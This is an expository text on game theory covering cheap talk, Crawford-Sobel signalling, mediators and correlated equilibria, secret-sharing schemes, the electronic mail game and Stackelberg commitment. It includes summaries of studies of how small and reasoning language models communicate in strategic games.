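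The size of the effect varies a good deal between experiments. Charness reports an earlier test in which both players sent messages at once. They announced stag 81% of the time but hunted it only 42% of the time, compared with 19% without messages. When Charness used the same payoffs with one message per pair, both players hunted stag in 84% of pairs. He suggested that two simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret, that people may trust paper more than a computer screen, or that the two groups of students had different expectations of one another. He could not say which explanation was right.

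### Language models that announce their plans

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, studied the same kind of talk between language models. They used four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2. Pairs of agents played ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt, Snowdrift (another name for Chicken) or Harmony, without knowing how many rounds there would be. In half of the pairs, each agent sent the other one sentence before each round. They presented every game in six settings, such as business or international relations, and ran 19,200 pairs in all.

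Agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting, 71 showed a statistically significant fall in switching and five a significant rise.

Talk also made the agents more cooperative. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both cooperated in 72% of rounds, up from 42%. This doesn't contradict the proof that promises change nothing, which covers only a single round. Repeated games with no known end can have cooperative equilibria, and messages might help players reach one.

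In Harmony, both players get 5 if both choose action A and 0 if both choose B. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets 3 and the other gets 1. Action A is therefore strictly dominant. Without messages, Qwen agents switched actions 99.8% of the time and averaged 2.37 points, and Granite agents switched 92.7% of the time and averaged 2.45. Repetition does not explain these results, because a player who always chooses A gets at least 3 a round. Most of the pairs that alternated every round did so in step, both choosing A in one round and both B in the next.

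These agents earned less than their security level in a game where the players' interests do not conflict. They were therefore not strategic agents with the stated payoffs, so the results cannot refute theorems about such agents. Lorè and colleagues note that the pattern would fit a tendency to avoid repeating the label of the last action, but they did not test this.

With messages, switching in Harmony fell to 9.3% for Qwen and 15.5% for Granite, and both models averaged more than 4 points. Switching changed little for the other two models, which had been much steadier from the start. It fell from 13.4% to 11.0% for Gemma and from 27.9% to 24.1% for Falcon, so Qwen and Granite account for about 96% of the average fall in this game.

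The messages' content only partly explained the effect. In a follow-up, Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded games, changed the text just before each decision, and calculated how likely the model was to switch. For Qwen, the partner's real message lowered this probability by 12.9 percentage points compared with no message. Four unrelated sentences, beginning "The sky is blue", lowered it by 7.4 points when labelled as extra text, but raised it by 8.2 points when labelled as the partner's message. For Falcon, the unrelated sentences had about the same effect as the real message. No one could have predicted these numbers from a game's payoffs, and they may well differ for larger models or models trained to reason at length.

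### Talk about what only one side knows

Players also talk about facts that only one of them knows. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, a firm has to give Sally either a demanding job or an undemanding one, and only she knows whether her ability is high or low. Suppose she would enjoy the demanding job only if her ability is high. Then she wants the same assignment as the firm, so she tells it the truth.

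Now suppose the demanding job pays more and Sally wants it whatever her ability. The firm then can't learn anything about her ability from what she says, because she would send whichever message gave her the best chance of getting the job, whether her ability was high or low.

In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analyzed the cases between these extremes. In the standard version of their model, the *state* ω is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. A sender observes ω and sends a message to a receiver, who reads it and chooses an action a. The receiver's payoff is −(a − ω)², which is highest when a equals ω. The sender's payoff is −(a − ω − b)², which is highest when a equals ω + b. The number b is the sender's *bias*, and both players know it.

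If b is above zero, the sender cannot credibly state the exact number. If the receiver believed every report, the sender would add b to the truth. If the receiver then subtracted b from every report, the sender would add 2b, and so on. Vague messages can avoid this problem by leaving the sender no way to exaggerate only slightly.

To see how, suppose that different messages lead the receiver to choose different actions, a₁ < a₂ < … < a_N. The sender wants whichever action is closest to ω + b. It is indifferent between two neighbouring actions when ω + b lies halfway between them, prefers the lower one for smaller states and prefers the higher one for larger states. The states that lead to the same action therefore form an interval. Let the boundaries of these intervals be t₀ = 0, t₁, …, t_N = 1. The sender's indifference at a boundary means that

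t_j + b = (a_j + a_{j+1}) / 2.

A receiver who knows only that the state is in a given interval does best by choosing its midpoint, so a_j = (t_{j−1} + t_j)/2. Substituting this into the equation and rearranging gives

t_{j+1} − t_j = (t_j − t_{j−1}) + 4b.

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. The N lengths add up to 1, so the lowest interval has length (1 − 2bN(N − 1))/N. This must be positive, so N intervals are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1.

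### A bias of 0.12

With b = 0.12, the expression 2bN(N − 1) is 0.48 for two intervals and 1.44 for three, so there can be at most two intervals. The lower interval has length (1 − 0.48)/2 = 0.26, and the upper one has length 0.26 + 0.48 = 0.74. In effect, the sender can say only "low" for states in [0, 0.26) or "high" for states in [0.26, 1]. The receiver responds with the midpoints, 0.13 and 0.63.

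A sender who sees exactly 0.26 wants the action 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both 0.13 and 0.63, and so is indifferent between them. A sender who sees 0.20 wants 0.32 and would like the receiver to think the state is slightly higher than it is. But the only available exaggeration leads to 0.63, which is 0.31 too high, while the truth leads to 0.13, which is only 0.19 too low. The sender therefore says "low".

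The receiver's expected loss, the average of (a − ω)², is (0.26³ + 0.74³)/12 = 0.035. With no information, the receiver would choose 0.5 and expect to lose 1/12, or 0.083, so the message removes more than half of the loss. When the receiver chooses the average state given the message, the sender's expected loss is always b² = 0.0144 more than the receiver's. The sender therefore expects to lose 0.050 here, but would lose only 0.0144 if the receiver always learned the exact state. In this model, the sender would choose full disclosure if it could commit to a disclosure rule before seeing the state, but talk alone does not let it make that commitment.

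### The most that talk can convey

The calculation gives an upper limit on how much talk can convey, because there is always an equilibrium in which it conveys nothing, which economists call *babbling*. If the receiver ignores every message, the sender may as well send them at random, and the receiver is then right to ignore them. When b is 1/4 or more, even two intervals are impossible and babbling is the only equilibrium.

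Farrell and Rabin considered babbling absurd when two people share a language and neither has a reason to lie, as when Sally and the firm want the same assignment. But they also argued against assuming that players will convey as much as they can. In one of their examples, Sally knows which of two tasks needs doing. The firm can hire her for either task, or as a manager who chooses the task herself. Sally gets 2 if she is hired for the right task and 3 if she is hired as a manager. The firm gets 5 from hiring her for the right task, −2 for the wrong one and 3 for making her a manager. If it thinks the two tasks are equally likely to be right, it expects only 1.5 from guessing, so it makes her a manager. Sally would therefore rather not reveal what she knows.

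There is still an equilibrium in which Sally reveals the right task. It requires the firm to interpret everything she might say, including "I won't tell you", as naming one task or the other. This is logically consistent but very implausible between people who speak English.

The limit also depends on having one sender, one message and no penalty for lying. Suppose two senders see the same state, both have an upward bias, and the receiver acts on the lower of their simultaneous reports. If one sender tells the truth, the other can't raise the action by exaggerating, and understating would move it further from the level that sender wants. Telling the exact truth is therefore an equilibrium, but a fragile one, because both senders would gain by agreeing to exaggerate.

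Aumann and Hart (2003) showed in *Long Cheap Talk* that players can sometimes achieve more by talking at length than by sending a single message, even if only one of them has private information.

Now suppose lying reduces the sender's payoff by k times the square of the gap between the report and the truth. If the receiver's action rises by the same amount as the report, a sender who already exaggerates by e gains at a rate of 2b by exaggerating slightly more and loses at a rate of 2ke, so the two balance when e = b/k. The receiver can then subtract the expected exaggeration and learn the state. If reports may go above 1, this makes full revelation possible, with an exaggeration that starts at zero for the lowest state and climbs towards b/k. Even a small penalty for lying changes the limit, because the messages are no longer cheap talk.

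### How much do language models reveal?

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) turned the model into a test for language models. They told each language model the state, its bias and both players' payoffs, and asked for a single message to the receiver. They used five levels of bias and 200 states. Some prompts were neutral, some told the language model to maximise its own payoff, and some stressed honesty. They preregistered a plan for four language models and later added four reasoning models and two more prompts, for 39,569 calls in all.

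The receiver was a statistical procedure trained on messages and true states to estimate the state from the message. To measure how much the messages revealed, Hasani Balyani and colleagues divided the states into 20 equal bins. A score of 1 means that the messages identify the bin, and 0 means that they reveal nothing about it. The averages below leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the format rules in 16.4% of its messages.

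| Bias | Intervals in the most informative equilibrium | Score in that equilibrium | Average score of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models revealed less as their bias grew, as theory predicts for the most informative equilibrium, but they always revealed far more than any equilibrium with a single message allows. They mostly reported the state ω plus their bias b. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of ω + b. Telling the models to maximise their payoff made almost no difference.

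In another condition, the prompt gave the models the number of intervals in the most informative equilibrium. The four reasoning models named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four models did so in at most 0.5%. To find out whether the reasoning models were calculating the intervals, Hasani Balyani and colleagues also gave them a number that was too high by two, for which no equilibrium exists. Gemini 3.5 Flash still named an interval from the true equilibrium in 9% to 35% of messages. GPT-5.5 did so in at most 2%, compared with 65% to 80% when it had the right number. It may have calculated the intervals for whatever number it received, or reproduced a formula from its training data.

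The original analysis missed these results almost completely. Its decoder fitted a straight line from the first number in each message to the state, which worked when the messages were plain numbers. With the hint, some messages named "Interval 7" and others gave a range such as 0.51 to 0.74, so the decoder put 7 and 0.51 on the same scale. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the correct seven-interval partition in 80% of its messages, but the analysis found only two intervals and gave a score of 0.17. A decoder that handled each format separately gave a score of 0.54. Hasani Balyani and colleagues then checked the wording of the messages without fitting anything, and the figures for correctly named intervals come from that check.

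These results don't contradict Crawford and Sobel's theorem, which concerns a sender and a receiver whose strategies are best replies to each other. The receiver here adjusted to whatever the sender did instead of acting as a player, so the sender would have gained nothing by adding 0.12 or 0.24 to every report. At a bias of 0.12, the sender loses 0.0144 by revealing the state to such a receiver and 0.050 by using the two equilibrium intervals. The hint increased the models' own losses in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the models would be vague when vagueness benefited them, as Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge.

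People also reveal more than the equilibrium allows, even when the receiver is another person. In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Cai and Wang (2003) ran a similar game with students in Los Angeles. The state was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, the receiver chose a whole number from 1 to 9, and no two students played each other more than once. Cai and Wang measured the correlation between the state and the message, which is 1 if senders always tell the truth and 0 if they babble.

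| Bias | Correlation in the most informative equilibrium | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.39 |

At a bias of 4, babbling is the only equilibrium, so receivers should ignore the messages, but they still responded to them. The correlation between message and action was 0.54. Receivers averaged 65.8 points, compared with the 71.6 they would have expected from ignoring the messages, while senders got 36.9 instead of 29.5. Cai and Wang found no sign that players learned to behave differently over 31 rounds.

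Cai and Wang explained the results by differences in how far people think ahead. Some senders tell the truth, and some receivers believe everything. Other senders expect to be believed and name the action they want, and some receivers see through this and subtract the bias. About three-quarters of the students fit a category of this kind, and the resulting mixture, with some random noise, reproduced the observed payoffs and correlations quite well.

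The language models' usual report, ω + b, is exactly what a sender who expects to be believed would send. Except when the state is low, it is also close to what a sender with a lying cost of k = 1 would send to a receiver who discounts every report. The reports alone cannot show whether the models expected the receiver to believe them.

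## When can messages replace a trusted mediator?

Two drivers in Chicken can avoid a crash by each saying "heads" or "tails" and letting the result settle who gives way. A *mediator*, a trusted third party that sends each player a private recommendation, can sometimes do better. It could not with the Chicken payoffs used so far, because the drivers' payoffs add up to 6 whether one of them swerves or both do, and the coin toss already gives them 3 each. When Robert Aumann introduced the idea in 1974, his example contained payoffs that make mutual swerving more valuable:

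| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Go straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The coin toss now gives each driver 4.5 on average. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 2/3 and gets 14/3, or about 4.67, on average.

Suppose instead that a mediator picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and tells each driver only what that driver should do. A driver told to go straight knows that the other was told to swerve, so if the other obeys, obeying yields 7 and swerving yields 6. A driver told to swerve knows that the other is equally likely to have been given either instruction. If the other obeys, swerving yields an average of (6 + 2)/2 = 4, and going straight yields an average of (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Each driver therefore does best to obey if the other does, and when both obey, each has an expected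 payoff of (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5.

### Recommendations worth obeying

A *correlated equilibrium* is a probability distribution p over outcomes that passes this test. For every player i, every action a that the mediator might recommend to i, and every alternative b,

Σ p(a, s) [uᵢ(a, s) − uᵢ(b, s)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all combinations s of the other players' actions. These conditions are linear in the probabilities, so linear programming can find the best correlated equilibrium. In this game, the highest total comes from recommending mutual swerving half of the time and each of the other two outcomes a quarter of the time, which gives each driver 5.25. A driver who hears "swerve" then expects 14/3 from either action, so the mediator can't recommend mutual swerving any more often without tempting the drivers to disobey.

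The recommendations have to be private. If each driver could hear both recommendations and both were "swerve", each would go straight, to get 7 instead of 6.

A mediator who can only recommend actions cannot persuade a strategic player to take a strictly dominated one, so recommendations alone cannot bring about cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. A mediator who can act on the players' behalf changes the game itself. Mediators also cannot improve on Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, as Forges and Ray (2024) note in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*.

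Even in Chicken, obeying the mediator is a driver's best choice only if they expect the other driver to obey too. Forges and Ray report that the vast majority of people in laboratory experiments follow a mediator's recommendations, but that it is hard to work out why.

Players can also be in a correlated equilibrium without a mediator, because their private information may be correlated for other reasons. Aumann proved in 1987 that players are always in a correlated equilibrium if they have a common prior and their rationality is common knowledge. The two rational drivers who crashed because each was sure the other would swerve did not have a common prior, since each gave the crash zero probability.

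### When the mediator also listens

If players have private information, a mediator can collect it before making recommendations. Suppose Sally is equally likely to have high or low ability, and only she knows which. A firm can give her a demanding job, an ordinary job or a training course. Sally's payoff comes first:

| | Demanding job | Ordinary job | Training course |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High ability** | 3, 4 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
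| **Low ability** | 1, 0 | 2, 3 | 0, 4 |

If Sally can only send the firm a single message, the firm learns nothing useful. Suppose some message would get her the demanding job. She would always send it if her ability were high, so any other message would reveal low ability and lead to the course, which she likes least. So she would also send it if her ability were low. The firm can do no better than offer the ordinary job every time, which gives it 3.

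A mediator can help by randomizing its recommendations. If Sally reports high ability, the mediator recommends the demanding job with probability 0.8 and the ordinary job otherwise. If she reports low ability, it recommends the ordinary job with probability 0.6 and the course otherwise. If her ability is low, she expects a payoff of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from honesty and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 from lying, so she has no reason to lie. If her ability is high, she expects 2.6 from honesty and 0.6 from lying.

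When the firm hears "ordinary job", it thinks Sally's ability is low with probability 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 3/4. The ordinary job and the course are then both worth 3 to it, so it has no reason to disobey. The other two recommendations reveal her ability, and the firm gets 4 by following them. Overall it expects 3.6 instead of 3. Sally couldn't add the noise herself, because once she knew her ability was high, she would always send the message that led to the demanding job.

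This is a *communication equilibrium*, in which no player can gain by lying to the mediator, disobeying it, or both. Forges (1986) proposed the concept in *An Approach to Communication Equilibria*, and Roger Myerson developed it at about the same time. Any outcome that players can reach in equilibrium by exchanging messages is also a communication equilibrium outcome. This is because a mediator could ask the players for their private information, simulate the whole conversation, and tell each player which action it would have taken. A player who could gain by lying to this mediator could also have gained in the real conversation by behaving as if its information were different. Economists call this the *revelation principle*.

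The revelation principle assumes that reporting and processing information does not lower players' payoffs. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) describes a game in which computation does lower payoffs, and reporting everything truthfully to a mediator is never an equilibrium. The game still has an equilibrium in which players send a mediator the first few bits of their information and follow its advice.

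### Four or more players

To replace the mediator in Chicken, the players must pick an outcome at random without letting anyone bias the choice, and each driver must learn only his or her own action. Gerardi (2002), in *Unmediated Communication in Games with Complete and Incomplete Information*, gives a simple procedure that does this if everyone follows it. Suppose Carol and Dave help the drivers, Ann and Bob. They number the outcomes 1 (both swerve), 2 (only Bob swerves) and 3 (only Ann swerves). Bob learns his action as follows:

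1. Carol secretly chooses two random shuffles of the numbers 1 to 3. The first turns a draw into an outcome, and the second turns an outcome into a code.
2. Carol tells Dave the combined effect of the two shuffles, so he can turn a draw into a code without learning the outcome.
3. Dave secretly draws a number and sends Bob its code.
4. Carol sends Bob a table that gives his action for each code.

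Suppose the first shuffle turns draws 1, 2 and 3 into outcomes 3, 1 and 2, and the second turns outcomes 1, 2 and 3 into codes 2, 1 and 3. If Dave draws 2, the outcome is 1 and the code is 2. Bob's instructions in Carol's table are to swerve for codes 1 and 2 and to go straight for code 3, so he swerves without knowing whether Ann will. Carol doesn't know the draw, and Dave doesn't know which outcome it stands for.

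Dave could still send Bob a false code. Imre Bárány solved this problem for four or more players by having two players send each message. A receiver who gets conflicting versions stops the conversation, everyone checks the record, and the others hold the liar to the lowest payoff they can force. Bárány showed that players can use this method to reproduce any correlated equilibrium with rational probabilities, and Forges extended the result to players with private information.

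Elchanan Ben-Porath pointed out that these threats may be empty. Punishing a liar can hurt the punishers, and a receiver who notices a lie may prefer to keep quiet. For games with five or more players, Gerardi avoided the problem by having three players send each message. The receiver follows the majority, so a single liar achieves nothing and nobody has to carry out a threat. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) proved that four players are enough without relying on empty threats.

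### Why three players cannot set a time limit

Bárány showed with an example that, in general, three players need some way to punish liars. Ben-Porath proposed a scheme for three players who can threaten to revert to another equilibrium that is worse for all of them. But Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007) proved in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* that this scheme can't work in every game, because it always ends within a fixed number of rounds.

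In the counterexample, three players each hold part of a secret, which is either 0 or 1, and each must guess the secret. A player gets 1 if everyone guesses correctly, 2 if it guesses correctly and someone else doesn't, and −3 if it guesses wrong. A mediator can collect the parts and tell everyone the secret. A player who withheld its part would have to guess without knowing the secret, and would expect to lose.

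Suppose the players try to do this by talking for at most a fixed number of rounds. In the round when the last player would learn the secret, another player can send that player a false message and still receive the messages it needs itself. The sender will then guess correctly whatever the others do, so they can no longer punish it, and it gets 2 whenever its false message makes someone else guess wrong. A scheme that works in such games therefore can't have a fixed limit on the number of rounds, although the average number can be small.

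### Coalitions and faulty players

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by deviating alone, but a group may still gain by deviating together. Suppose each of several players chooses 0 or 1. If at most one player chooses 1, everyone gets 0. If two or more choose 1, each of them gets 1 and everyone else gets −1. Everyone choosing 0 is an equilibrium, but any two players can gain by switching to 1 together.

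In 2006 Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern studied equilibria that are *(k, t)-robust*. In such an equilibrium, t players whose preferences nobody knows can't harm the others whatever they do, and no coalition of up to k other players can deviate in a way that benefits all its members, even with help from those t. The question is whether n players, by talking to each other, can reproduce every (k, t)-robust equilibrium that a mediator makes possible, and keep it robust.

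Messages can replace a trusted mediator if n is greater than 3k + 3t. The proof uses *secret sharing*, which hides a number as the value at zero of a random polynomial of degree m = k + t. Each player i receives the polynomial's value at i. Any m players together learn nothing about the number, because their values are consistent with every possible number, but m + 1 true values determine it.

Up to m players may lie when the group recovers the secret. The true polynomial still fits at least n − m of the reported values. Any other polynomial of degree m agrees with the true one at no more than m points, so it fits at most m true values and m lies. The group can therefore identify the true polynomial if n − m > 2m, that is, if n > 3m. Players can also add and multiply shared numbers without revealing them, so they can carry out the mediator's whole calculation.

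Abraham and colleagues worked out what smaller groups need. The last two columns show the smallest group for one deviator alone, and for one deviator and one faulty player:

| Condition | What the players also need | Result | k = 1, t = 0 | k = 1, t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n > 3k + 3t | Nothing | Exact | 4 | 7 |
| n > 2k + 3t | Known payoffs and a way to punish deviators | Exact | 3 | 6 |
| n > 2k + 2t | A way to broadcast to everyone | Approximate | 3 | 5 |
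| n > k + 3t | Cryptography | Approximate | 2 | 5 |
| n > k + t | Cryptography and a trusted list of everyone's public keys | Approximate | 2 | 3 |

"Approximate" means that a player may be able to gain by deviating, but the players can make that possible gain as small as they like. If a group is too small for its row, talk with that row's resources cannot replace the mediator in at least one game, though it may still do so in others. The first row assumes the least about the players. They don't need to know one another's payoffs, and t of them needn't be strategic at all, but the rest still need a reason to expect each other to follow the scheme.

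All of these thresholds assume that messages arrive in regular rounds. If messages can take arbitrarily long, nobody can distinguish a silent player from a slow one, so the group may have to recover a secret from only n − m values, of which m may still be lies. The true polynomial then fits at least n − 2m of them, so the same argument requires n > 4m. *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2018) proves that n > 4k + 4t is enough in this setting, or n > 3k + 3t if the players accept a small error. *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* (Geffner and Halpern, 2021) proves that exact replacement is impossible in general when n ≤ 4k + 4t.

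These schemes also need private channels that nobody can intercept. Abraham and colleagues acknowledged that people must then trust the channels and the list of keys instead of a mediator, but thought that this might be easier.

### Two players and a code neither can break

If Ann and Bob are alone, nobody else can help them keep secrets from each other. By talking openly they can choose between Nash equilibria, as in the coin toss, but they can't equal the mediator's 5 each. Dodis, Halevi and Rabin (2000), in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem*, showed that they can do so with cryptography:

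1. Ann writes down the three pairs of recommendations, shuffles the pairs, encrypts each recommendation separately and sends them all to Bob.
2. Bob picks a pair and disguises the encryption of Ann's recommendation, which some encryption schemes allow him to do without reading it. He sends it back to her.
3. Ann decrypts it and learns her action, but can't tell which pair it came from.
4. Ann reveals all of Bob's recommendations in their shuffled order, with proof that they are the ones she encrypted. Bob reads the one from the pair he picked.

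Along the way, Ann and Bob each prove that they are following the instructions, without revealing their secrets. If either catches the other cheating, the one who caught it goes straight as punishment, which leaves the cheat with at most 2. Since no driver can get more than 7, a cheat would have to escape detection more than 60% of the time to expect more than 5. With long enough keys, the chance of escaping is negligible.

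This threat is credible in Chicken, because a driver who expects the cheater to swerve wants to go straight anyway. Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen proved in *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk* that in some other games, no cryptographic protocol can replace the mediator without empty threats. *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* gives a version of the scheme that avoids empty threats for some correlated equilibria.

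The scheme also depends on the players having limited computing power. If Bob could break the encryption, he could always pick the pair that tells him to go straight and Ann to swerve, and get 7. Ann could not detect this in a single game. The theorem therefore covers only players who cannot break the encryption, and it assumes that suitable encryption exists, which nobody has proved.

Another option is a device that gives two players correlated private signals before they talk. Forges and Vida (2013) showed in *Implementation of communication equilibria by correlated cheap talk* that the players can then reproduce essentially every communication equilibrium by talking directly, although in general the conversation can't be limited to a fixed length.

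### Messages that may not arrive

Every scheme so far assumes that messages eventually get through. In the *coordinated attack* problem, which *Common knowledge revisited* traces to work by Gray in 1978, messages may be lost. Two generals are camped on opposite sides of an enemy. They want to attack together, and neither will ever attack alone. They have no plan yet, and can communicate only through messengers whom the enemy may capture.

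Suppose some protocol sometimes leads the two generals to attack. Among the cases in which they attack, take one with the fewest delivered messages. If the last of those messages had not arrived, and no later one had either, its sender would have seen no difference and would still have attacked. The other general would have attacked too, because neither ever attacks alone. They would then have attacked after one fewer delivered message, which contradicts the choice of case. The only case left is an attack without any delivered messages, but the generals have no plan to do that.

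Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, proved that whenever the generals attack under a correct protocol, it must be common knowledge that they are attacking, and that unreliable messages cannot create common knowledge. These results hold for any agents who can act only on the information they have, regardless of their intelligence or computing power.

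The generals might, however, accept some risk of attacking alone. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) studies such a game. In a simplified version, the enemy is equally likely to be ready or unready, and only the first general finds out which. If both generals attack an unready enemy, each gets 1. A general who attacks alone or attacks a ready enemy gets −2, and one who holds back gets 0. Attacking is therefore worthwhile only if it succeeds with probability above 2/3.

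If the enemy is not ready, the first general's computer automatically emails the second's, which confirms receipt. The first computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has a 10% chance of getting lost, and each general sees only how many messages his own computer has sent.

The first general holds back if the enemy is ready. If the second general has received nothing, he thinks the enemy is ready with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05) = 91%, so he holds back too. If the first general's computer has sent one message and received no confirmation, either the message got lost (probability 10%) or it arrived and the confirmation got lost (probability 9%). The first general therefore thinks the second has probably heard nothing and will hold back. An attack would succeed with probability at most 9/19, or 47%, so the first general also holds back.

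The same calculation then applies to the second general after one message, to the first after two, and so on. Neither ever attacks, even after a thousand messages. Making the emails more reliable doesn't help, because the earlier of the two possible message losses is always slightly more likely. *Faulty Communication* finds that the result also holds with more realistic message timing and more than two players.

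This argument assumes much more about the generals than the coordinated attack proof does. After a thousand messages, the argument requires about a thousand steps of reasoning about what the other general will do, and a general who doubts that the other would reason that far might attack.

The automatic confirmations cause the problem. If the first computer sent one message and the second never replied, the first general could attack whenever the enemy was unready and expect 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7. The second would attack if he received the message, knowing that the first was attacking. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) shows that a mediator can also help. If a third party emails both generals at once, a general who receives the message believes with probability 0.9 that the other has received it too. This is above 2/3, so both can attack.

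Dov Monderer and Dov Samet analyzed such cases in general in 1989. A fact is *common p-belief* if everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone does, and so on. When both generals have received the mediator's message, it is common 0.9-belief that the enemy is unready. In the email game, that fact never becomes common p-belief for any p of 1/2 or more, however many messages arrive. Monderer and Samet proved that if p is close enough to 1, and the players are likely enough to hold such beliefs, equilibria under common knowledge have close counterparts in which nobody can gain more than a little by deviating.

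One general may still attack alone. If the mediator's two messages get lost independently, this happens in 18% of the cases in which the enemy is unready. Sending each general three copies would reduce this to 0.2%, but no number of copies would reduce it to zero.

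## What does a player gain or lose by binding itself?

A promise to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma is worthless because the speaker remains free to defect. A *binding commitment* removes that freedom. It is a choice that a player makes in advance, cannot later revise, and lets the others observe. Suppose Ann chooses the row and Bob the column in this game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
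| **Bottom** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Top is strictly dominant for Ann because it gives her 1 more than Bottom whatever Bob chooses. Bob therefore expects Top and chooses Left, and Ann gets 2. If she can commit to Bottom before he moves, Bob chooses Right and she gets 3. Just announcing Bottom wouldn't change his choice, because he would still expect her to choose Top.

Ann is the *leader* and Bob the *follower*. Economists call this a *leadership game*, or a Stackelberg game after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied competition between two firms this way in 1934.

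Ann can do even better by committing to a mixed strategy. If she chooses Bottom with probability p, Bob expects 1 − p from Left and p from Right, so he chooses Right when p is above 1/2. Ann then expects 4(1 − p) + 3p = 4 − p, so she wants the lowest p at which Bob still chooses Right. At p = 1/2 Bob is indifferent, and if he chooses Right, Ann expects 3.5.

Committing to a mixed strategy is different from tossing a coin to decide which row to commit to, as *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) points out for a nearly identical game. If Ann did the latter, Bob would see how the coin landed and answer Top with Left and Bottom with Right, so she would average only 2.5. To get 3.5, she has to bind herself to obey the coin and keep the result from Bob.

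Security agencies are in a similar position. An attacker who watches an airport can learn how often guards patrol each terminal, but not where they will be tomorrow. Models of this kind have helped schedule patrols at Los Angeles airport and assign air marshals to flights.

### What the leader can count on

A leader who can commit to any mixed strategy does at least as well as in any Nash or correlated equilibrium of the same game without commitment. This is the main result of *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010), and it assumes a single follower who sees the commitment and plays a best reply. If the follower is sometimes indifferent, the leader may have a range of equilibrium payoffs, and the result is then a comparison of those ranges.

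Even a mediator can't give the leader more than commitment can. In a correlated equilibrium, each action the mediator recommends to the follower corresponds to some mixture of the leader's actions, and the follower obeys because the recommended action is a best reply to that mixture. The leader's payoff is an average across these recommendations, so at least one of them gives the leader at least that average. The leader can therefore do at least as well by committing to the corresponding mixture. In the version of Chicken where mutual swerving is worth 6 each, the best mediator gave each driver 5.25, but a driver who commits to going straight gets 7.

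The other driver then gets only 2. In Ann's game, Bob gets 1 if Ann makes no commitment or commits to Bottom, but only 0.5 if she commits to the even mixture. But followers don't always lose. In the Stag Hunt, a leader who commits to stag gets both hunters their best outcome.

Sometimes the follower does better than the leader. In *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games*, von Stengel (2010) proved that in a broad class of symmetric games between two firms, the follower gets either more than the leader or less than it would if both moved at once. The second case occurs, for example, when two firms with no costs choose quantities and the price is 12 minus the total quantity. If they move simultaneously, each produces 4 and earns 16. If one leads, it produces 6 and earns 18, while the follower produces 3 and earns 9.

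Now suppose they choose prices, and each firm's sales equal 12 minus twice its own price plus the other firm's price. If they move simultaneously, each charges 4 and earns 32. If one moves first, it charges 4.29 and earns 32.1, while the follower charges 4.07 and earns 33.2. Both firms want to lead in the first market and follow in the second, so, as von Stengel observes, it is hard to predict who would move first if they could choose.

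The leader's guarantee has limits too. In zero-sum games, commitment doesn't raise the payoff a player can guarantee. The penalty kicker who goes left 38% of the time scores 80% whether or not the keeper knows that number. A kicker who had to commit to one side would score 70%, so being forced to commit without randomising can be worse than not committing. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* shows that a leader who can narrow down her action only in certain ways may also do worse, getting less than her lowest equilibrium payoff in the simultaneous game. With two or more followers, most of von Stengel and Zamir's conclusions fail.

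In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the guarantee is of little use. The follower defects against every action or mixed strategy the leader can commit to, so the leader's payoff is at most 1. A commitment to cooperate only if the other player does the same would be more useful, but it requires a way to check the other's commitment.

### Committing to what one will reveal

A player can also commit to a way of gathering and disclosing information. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants to convict every defendant and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent defendant as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

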